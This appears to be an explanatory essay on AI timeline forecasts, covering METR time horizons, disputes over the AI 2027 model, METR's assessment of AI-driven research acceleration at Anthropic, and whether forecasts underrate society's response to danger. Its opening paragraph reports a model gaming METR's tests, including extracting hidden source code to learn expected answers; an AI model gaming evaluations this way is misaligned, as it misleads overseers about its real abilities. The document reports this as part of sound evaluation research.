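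Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same test software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR got a horizon of about 11 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

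### How a task length becomes a date

The horizon's growth rate matters to forecasters at least as much as its current value. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days. In METR's January 2026 figures, the doubling time was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These numbers also depend on the choice of tasks. With the previous task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

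Suppose AI could replace a company's programmers once it could do tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 125-fold from 16 hours, which is just under seven doublings. That would take about 49 months if each doubling takes seven months, 28 months if it takes four, and 20 months if it takes 89 days. Counting from May 2026, AI would reach the 2,000-hour horizon between early 2028 and the middle of 2030.

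Setting the required horizon at one working year is a guess. For the model behind *AI 2027*, Lifland set it at ten years, while a fellow forecaster set it at a month and a half. The table shows how the forecast changes when both inputs vary.

| Required task length | Doublings from 16 hours | Months, at 7 months per doubling | Months, at 4 months | Months, at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (250 hours) | 4.0 | 28 | 16 | 12 |
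| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 | 28 | 20 |
| 10 working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 72 | 41 | 30 |

Two people who accept all of METR's measurements can therefore make forecasts five years apart, and the gap is even larger if they disagree about reliability. Both targets were for the 80% horizon, which METR measured at 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Starting from that figure adds 2.4 doublings to every row.

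Forecasters also disagree about whether the fast growth since 2024 will last. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a blog post, attributes much of it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. AI companies could increase this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but they can't keep doing so once it uses a large share. The author's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years at the faster pace would have left AI with horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied. The author also considers whether AI tools might instead speed up research enough to make growth faster still.

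The LEAP experts seem to have expected a sharp slowdown, or to have had little faith in the trend. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. Even at seven months per doubling, AI would get there in the autumn of 2027.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

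The table above assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 gave substantial weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters used the model to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can, but much faster and more cheaply.

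In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. His main objection was to that curve. With the forecasters' central settings, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The superhuman coder therefore arrives before then regardless of how good AI is today or how good it needs to be. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

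The curve produces very strange results just before it reaches infinity. On the same settings, AI would take about five weeks to go from tasks of a thousand working years to tasks of ten thousand.

titotal also showed how little the historical data constrain such a forecast. METR had published only 11 data points. He fitted two different curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the past closely. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The actual model had many more adjustable numbers, most of which the forecasters had set by judgement.

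He also found problems in the code. When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had guessed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The forecasters' preferred method was supposed to begin by extrapolating scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills. But the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of when AI would master the test instead of the fitted curve's, and the two differed considerably.

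The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding errors. The group's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that correcting a bug titotal had found in the calculation of research speed would have delayed its median by nine months. With Lifland's settings, all the corrections together, including some of the group's own, moved the median of the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

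The group kept the faster curve and said it should have given that curve more weight than the original 45%. It argued that an AI better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length that people can do, so its horizon would be infinite. The horizon can get from 16 hours to infinity with finite progress only if the doublings become easier. The group also argued that moving from a thousand-year project to a two-thousand-year one requires few new skills, while moving from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require a larger share of new ones.

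These arguments make it plausible that the doublings will speed up at some point, but they don't show that the speed-up has begun or that 10% is the right figure. Small changes in that figure move the date a lot. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45. The original model used 10% in every simulation that followed the faster curve, though a later version allowed for error in that figure.

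The group defended publishing the model by saying that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway. Someone choosing whether to spend years at law school, for example, is making an implicit forecast. Lifland thinks a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast because he thought precise dates would only make people overconfident, and he recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The group agreed with that recommendation but added that such plans must also work if AGI comes soon.

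### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the group replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, which tracks effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used to train an AI with the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm lets a company reach the same ability with half the computing power, effective compute has doubled.

The model's date for the automated coder depends on how much effective compute one would require. At first the forecasters estimated this from METR's data. Each chose the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, estimated how fast the horizon was growing, and judged whether each doubling would take less time than the last. The model converted these estimates into a level of effective compute and calculated when the leading company would reach it.

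Research automation then speeds up progress toward that level. The model adds the AI systems' coding to the human programmers', so effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more tasks. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a range of dates. Finally, each forecaster adjusts the range for anything they think the model missed.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because the AI Futures Project had switched to METR's new task set and added results from newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Both men had thought the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every four months and Lifland every 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the horizon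 he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, which moved his forecast about six months earlier at his new growth rate.

### Why the group added coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the group had concluded that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People who disagree about whether the doublings get shorter could also reach vastly different dates. So the group added two other ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive.

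The method it prefers uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. In the simplest version, the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

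This method has a clearer endpoint, but its starting point, the present uplift from AI, is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest credible value, based on a METR study of developers, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. If the other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027. Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR thinks its own study underestimated the effect because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part.

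The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The forecasters guess how much the leading company would earn when it first has an automated coder, and the model calculates when the index would reach the level that corresponds to that revenue. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends partly on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so the forecasters assumed slower growth than the recent trend.

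Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because the same person chose the inputs for each method and all three share the model's assumptions about how fast computing power and algorithms will improve. The group acknowledges that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results.

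In August the forecasters also corrected an assumption that had led them to overestimate the chance of very rapid progress after the automated coder. In the earlier version, a better algorithm improved the company's AI immediately. The revised version simulates the delay while the company trains a new model with that algorithm, as it must in practice.

The medians moved less than they had in April. Kokotajlo's moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Brendan Halstead, who gave his own forecast for the first time, put his at January 2029. The chart in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows that their ranges differ far more than their medians. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the automated coder would arrive by April 2030. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070, partly because he allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data. The group brought its dates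 forward again in November 2026.

### The dates side by side

Kokotajlo's median is about 22 years earlier than the LEAP experts' median, but one person could hold both views. AI might replace programmers at a leading company in 2027 and still need decades to beat the best tenth of professionals in every office job at a reasonable price. But the AI Futures Project does not expect such a long wait, so the two groups also disagree about what happens after AI replaces programmers.

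Not everyone who worries about AI expects powerful systems within a couple of years. A writer at Redwood Research thinks society is massively underprepared for powerful AI, but gave Anthropic's forecast of it by early 2027 only about a 6% chance of coming true.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Milestone | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | November 2027 |
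| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | As above | January 2029 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | As above | January 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 80% success on software tasks that take a person at least 8 hours | None stated | 2028 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 80% success on software tasks that take a person at least 8 hours | None stated | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None stated | August 2028 |
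| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None stated | October 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | The same AGI | As above | 2050 |

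## Is AI already speeding up AI research enough to bring the dates forward?

AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic enough to bring the dates forward, although outsiders can't check most of the best evidence. That evidence comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the increase came from its own use of AI. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. It is much less clear whether the speed-up can reinforce itself, as an intelligence explosion requires.

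### What METR measured

METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Their list of what they saw, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, the efficiency of the company's algorithms, staff surveys, counts of merged code and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Two of its own specialists in measuring research speed collected data and did analysis for the project, so METR depended on the company for its material, though it drew its own conclusions.

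In the main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did before.

This result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card, the technical document that accompanied Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)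 reports that METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer models.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the confidence interval. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though some of the team disagreed. Those in the majority would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

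METR gives several reasons why its estimate could be too high. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are also the easiest to train models on, so scores may rise faster than usefulness in messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. If a normal rate for those years was 20% higher than Anthropic's actual rate, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how quickly the models' real-world effects were growing.

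### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's speedup that doesn't involve AI doing research would be that its training compute began to grow faster. METR is confident that this was not the cause. Anthropic uses more computing power than before, but the growth in its training compute had not accelerated.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have raised the pace. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, such causes may have started the speed-up, but they don't explain why it lasted. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI.

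A pace of 1.9 times the historical rate is an increase of 0.9. AI's 80% share of that increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would raise the pace to roughly 1.7 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also estimate that METR's findings imply 1.7. If the contributions are multiplied instead of added, the result is almost the same, at 1.67 (1.9 to the power of 0.8).

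Both inputs are uncertain, though, and the result depends heavily on them. If Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of only 1.3 and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI has raised the pace to just 1.15 times the old rate. If progress has sped up threefold and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the figure is 2.6 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. The low end of METR's range is compatible with his expectation, but METR's best guess is well above it.

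### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The conclusions did depend on it, and the public version leaves out most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

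METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, given the stakes. It says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it all.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended them in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that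 Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

That defence is partly reasonable, because publishing detailed instructions for speeding up AI research would be dangerous if faster AI research is dangerous. But the company being assessed chose which evidence the public could see, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

METR's conclusions deserve some weight because of how it is funded and what its team expected beforehand. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its researchers were not simply confirming what they already believed. However, nobody outside the two organisations can check the hidden part of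 the argument for mistakes.

### How Anthropic's own account changed

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, or if it expects this to happen. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

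The company's statements moved towards that threshold during the autumn. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In early November, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, and stated there that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

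Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The disagreement is small, because METR's estimate of 1.9 is almost at the threshold and its confidence interval includes values on both sides. A strict reader could count only the part of the speed-up that comes from AI, which gives 1.7 and puts Anthropic below the threshold. Cotra requires only that progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause.

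METR also examined the August report's claims in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had criticised Anthropic's methods before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of the company's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It considered Anthropic's staff survey too small and its questions too coarse, and it found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up well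 before AI could do research entirely by itself, and six months later METR found such a speed-up.

### Why twelvefold productivity is compatible with doubled progress

In October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. According to the Indian Express, this was double the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If everyone were really doing 12 times as much research, one would expect progress to more than double.

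The employees may have overestimated the effect. They answered informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR treats the results as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research had already raised doubts about an earlier survey. Redwood asked what the exact question was and how long people had spent answering it, and urged Anthropic to say so if the company did not consider the survey very meaningful.

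Even if the answers are accurate, they don't imply that research is progressing 12 times as fast, because staff work is only part of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 55 days of staff work and 45 days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff work 12 times as fast, it takes less than five days, but the 45 days of waiting remain. The project then takes about 50 days, half as long as before.

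Part of AI progress also comes from training models with more computing power, which faster programmers don't directly provide. Suppose half of Anthropic's historical progress came from more computing power and half from better methods. If the contribution from computing power stayed the same, the company would have to improve its methods 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This is one reason why, as Lifland and colleagues warn, speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

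METR's figure of 1.9 covers a whole year, and Anthropic's researchers spent much of that year using weaker AI than they had in October. Any benefit from the newest model will mostly show up in models the company has yet to finish.

Another estimate comes from the amount of code Anthropic produces. In the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But using standard economic models, he calculates that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. In one simple model, a researcher's output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives twice the output.

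Kwa assumes that new code is as good as old code and no more verbose. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, most of the increase could be padding. Others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and his conclusion.

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project had not expected anything like a 1.7-fold speed-up so soon. In August, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. When the group graded the scenario at the start of the year, this measure was its weakest result.

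All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

This was a very large revision. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of a SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median for the automated coder, an earlier milestone, was January 2030. Three months later, he expected the more advanced system to arrive more than two years before that date.

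The group used several methods, and cited METR's report as the biggest single influence on its forecasts.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace continues without any further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Staff productivity | The gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has recently | Late 2027 |
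| Speed-up per index point | Each extra point on the capabilities index adds more research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone is enough to sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The simulations that match METR's estimate are the right ones | February 2027 |

The research-taste method makes the most conservative assumption about feedback. It extends the past year's faster pace in a straight line until AI chooses and interprets experiments well enough to qualify as a SAR. It gives July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the inputs. The result doesn't require an intelligence explosion to have begun, but it does assume that last year's pace will continue and that the forecasters are right about how good AI's research taste already is.

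The productivity method extrapolates from the staff's own reports. The forecasters think those reports may be too optimistic, though they also suspect that assuming exponential growth is too conservative. The automation method uses Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI assists with, leads or does alone. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from the same company data and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

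The forecasters calculated how much extra research speed each point on the capability index had brought and how quickly that amount was rising. They got December 2027 if the staff's productivity reports are accurate, and July if all the speed-up from automation has come in the past year.

Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can sustain an intelligence explosion without more hardware. Sceptics dispute that assumption, so the prediction is unlikely to persuade them.

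The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model, which simulates how automation speeds up further research. The forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and the median of those had a SAR in February 2027. This is a standard way to update on new evidence, but it works poorly when a model has the wrong structure. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one simulation in 25 had reached that speed, so the simulations they kept were unusual. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, in which AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

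The group also tried keeping only the simulations that had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November. This made the predicted dates later, because AI's influence was growing more slowly in those simulations than in the others.

Forecasts based on those two figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Between May and November, AI's addition to the historical pace rose from 0.2 to 0.7. If it keeps rising by 0.5 every six months, progress will be 2.7 times as fast as the historical rate in November 2027. If it instead keeps multiplying by 3.5 every six months, progress will be almost ten times as fast. The two points fit either curve equally well, and both are rough estimates.

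The six methods aren't independent confirmations of 2027. They share METR's estimate, Anthropic's staff surveys or Anthropic's automation data, so one mistake about Anthropic could affect several of them. Evidence from Anthropic also doesn't show that its rivals have sped up as much. OpenAI, for example, has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They also looked for reasons why their August model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusion. The new evidence justifies earlier dates, but a forecaster who doesn't know which part of the old model failed should be cautious about replacing a wide range of dates with a single year.

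### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Someone can accept METR's best guess and still doubt that an intelligence explosion is near, because an explosion also requires the AI Futures Project's ratio *b* to be below 1, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

Suppose each doubling of AI's research ability makes research *s* times as fast, but the next doubling requires *d* times as much research. Each doubling then takes *b* = *d*/*s* times as long as the one before. If *d* is 1.6 and *s* is 1.8, *b* is 0.89, so the doublings come faster and faster, leading to an explosion. If *s* is only 1.4, *b* is 1.14 and each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI is still making research much faster than it would otherwise be.

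*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a paper that models whether feedback from AI could be strong enough to make the acceleration of AI research self-sustaining. METR's later assessment of Anthropic provides evidence about the current pace of progress, but not a reliable value for *b*. Estimating *b* reliably would require knowing how much harder the next round of improvements will be.

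A rising pace in 2026 doesn't settle the matter either, because a company speeds up as it hands more of its work to AI, even if the feedback is weak. In the earlier example of a 100-day project, making staff work twelve times as fast made the project twice as fast. Infinitely fast staff work would still leave 45 days of experiments, so the project could never be more than about 2.2 times as fast. To exceed that limit, the company would need more computing power for experiments, or AI with good enough research taste to learn the same things from fewer of them. This is why research taste matters so much in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

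METR looked for such limits in algorithms, data, and computing power for both training and experiments, and saw no evidence of significant ones in the next 12 months. This counts heavily against the view that the speed-up will stop almost at once. But METR changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks as it received more detailed information during the assessment, and it says it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outside economists can't test it.

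METR's best guess is now that AI assistance has substantially sped up an AI company's overall progress, which weakens an older argument from diminishing returns. Before the assessment, there was good reason to doubt that AI could noticeably change the overall pace, because each improvement is harder to find than the last and much of the progress comes from bigger training runs. METR itself says these two facts would make a substantial acceleration surprising. Diminishing returns may still stop the acceleration later.

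METR's headline figures measure how fast Anthropic's models improve, but not how much each improvement costs. If a company doubled its pace by tripling its research spending, each unit of progress would cost 50% more. It could keep accelerating only as long as its revenue or its investors could cover the cost. AI agents also use scarce computing power. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says loosely that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their AIs as ordinary customers do. It would be much harder for a company to multiply its use by 10,000 again.

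A very good assistant is also still far from a SAR. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions. A company in that position still needs people to choose the goals, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and decide what to try next. If AI remains poor at these tasks, better assistance will bring smaller and smaller gains because the speed of the human work will limit progress. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, but that is still well short of a company that no longer needs human researchers.

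Cotra writes in her subtitle that "if acceleration compounds", a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's next few models will provide some evidence on whether it does. If their scores keep rising at about 1.9 times the old rate while employees report ever larger productivity gains, something other than staff work is probably holding research back. If the scores rise even faster without a matching increase in computing power, it will be much harder to argue that the feedback is weak.

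## Do the forecasts underrate how people and institutions respond to danger?

The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 hold only if nobody deliberately slows AI development, so anyone who quotes them without that condition is probably underrating how people respond to danger. It is harder to judge whether forecasters also underrate people's ability to contain a dangerous AI once it exists. That depends mostly on how fast the danger grows and on whether defenders have AI they can trust.

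### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that forecasters too often expect people to sleepwalk into disaster. Karl Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to act in time to avert a bloody revolution. Schubert's other examples include forecasts of environmental disaster and the year 2000 computer problem. He thinks most of these dangers could have ended in catastrophe without hard work to prevent it, but that people often do that work when they are under pressure.

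Schubert gives two causes for the bias. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will stop it, and people confuse warnings with predictions. An engineer might warn that a dam will burst within five years unless its owners repair it, while fully expecting them to. If a newspaper then reports "engineer predicts dam will burst", it turns a sensible warning into a bad prediction. He suggests that forecasters have a reason to blur the two. A flat prediction of disaster alarms people more than a warning of disaster if nobody acts, because everyone knows that somebody will act.

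One reader compared Schubert's claim to a law proposed by the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert replied that his claim was only one reason for less pessimism, and that stronger reasons might point the other way. He also acknowledged that people who study existential risk may have already corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected.

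Another reader listed disasters that people failed to prevent, including the First World War, the sinking of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. These show that sleepwalking happens, which is consistent with Schubert's claim that people expect it more often than it occurs. Testing that claim would take a representative sample of past warnings, as a third reader pointed out, and the examples that come to mind are unlikely to be representative.

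After these comments, Schubert added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The disaster may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or matter less to voters than their immediate concerns. Conflicts and free-riding may prevent cooperation, or the problem may be technically harder than people thought. He gave AGI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. Superintelligence could plausibly meet every condition on the list, so his argument may apply less to AI than to most other dangers.

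### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast of disaster can become less accurate because people believe it. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if people see no reason to worry, and the higher the published forecast, the more they do to prevent it. If the published forecast is *p*, the actual chance is

0.6 − 0.5*p*

| Published forecast | Actual chance of disaster |
|---|---|
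| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

Suppose people respond to a published forecast of disaster by taking precautions, so that the actual chance is 60% minus half the forecast. If a forecaster announces 60%, the chance falls to 30%. If she then corrects her forecast to 30%, people relax and the chance rises to 45%. Only a forecast of 40% remains true after she publishes it, because it solves *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

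A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post that builds on Schubert's, points out that if the chance of disaster changes smoothly with the forecast, there is always a forecast that stays accurate after people respond to it. There may be no such forecast if people respond only above some threshold. For example, every forecast would be wrong if a government ignored those below 50%, leaving the chance of disaster at 70%, but acted on those of 50% or more, cutting the chance to 20%.

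The self-consistent forecast may not do the most good. In the table, announcing 100% reduces the chance of disaster to 10%, but the forecaster will probably look foolish afterwards and find it harder to persuade people next time. According to the blog post, climate scientists face a similar dilemma, because they worry that governments will feel less need to act if forecasts already assume that action.

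Conditional forecasts avoid the problem. A forecaster can say that the chance is 60% if nobody responds and 10% if people respond as strongly as they can. Publishing those figures may affect how people respond, but it doesn't make either of them wrong. But once people have responded, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the higher figure is very hard to score. Conditional forecasts can also expose hidden disagreements. The blog post suggests that AI experts' estimates of the risk differ so widely partly because some experts assume, without saying so, that there will be strict regulation and heavy spending on safety, while others don't.

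The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no deliberate slowdown, so sleepwalk bias can't make it too early. But the bias can still mislead a reader who forgets that assumption.

### Delay and containment

The objection that forecasters underrate the human response could be about when superintelligence will arrive or how much harm it will do, since people might slow development or limit the damage while it continues. Either could happen without the other. A one-year pause would do little for safety if researchers learned nothing useful during it, and better air filters and more secure software could save many lives without delaying superintelligence.

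The objection is plainly right about unconditional forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks it could arrive in 2027, accepts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that timelines become longer if AI companies or governments act together to slow development.

Matthew Barnett applied Schubert's argument to AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He thought many stories about AI risk relied on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In one of them, by the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, a malicious person uses AI to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills, and that a similar disaster caused by a new technology that grew more powerful every year would frighten them much more.

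Barnett's evidence was the burst of activity in 2023, when AI was still doing little harm, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, a British summit and hearings in Congress. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful AI models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so early attention does not always last. But one reversal doesn't refute Barnett's prediction, which was about a trend over more than a decade.

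Barnett was arguing partly against an older picture of how superintelligence would arrive. In a 2011 debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a small team building a self-improving AI in a basement, with an intelligence explosion following in weeks or hours. Society would have nothing to respond to until it was too late. By 2023, when AI was already a large and visible industry, Barnett reasonably considered this scenario very unlikely. But he also expected AI to improve "continuously and noticeably over years", giving regulators time to learn. Someone who expects most of the progress to happen within a few months won't accept that AI will improve so gradually.

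### How people respond in AI 2027

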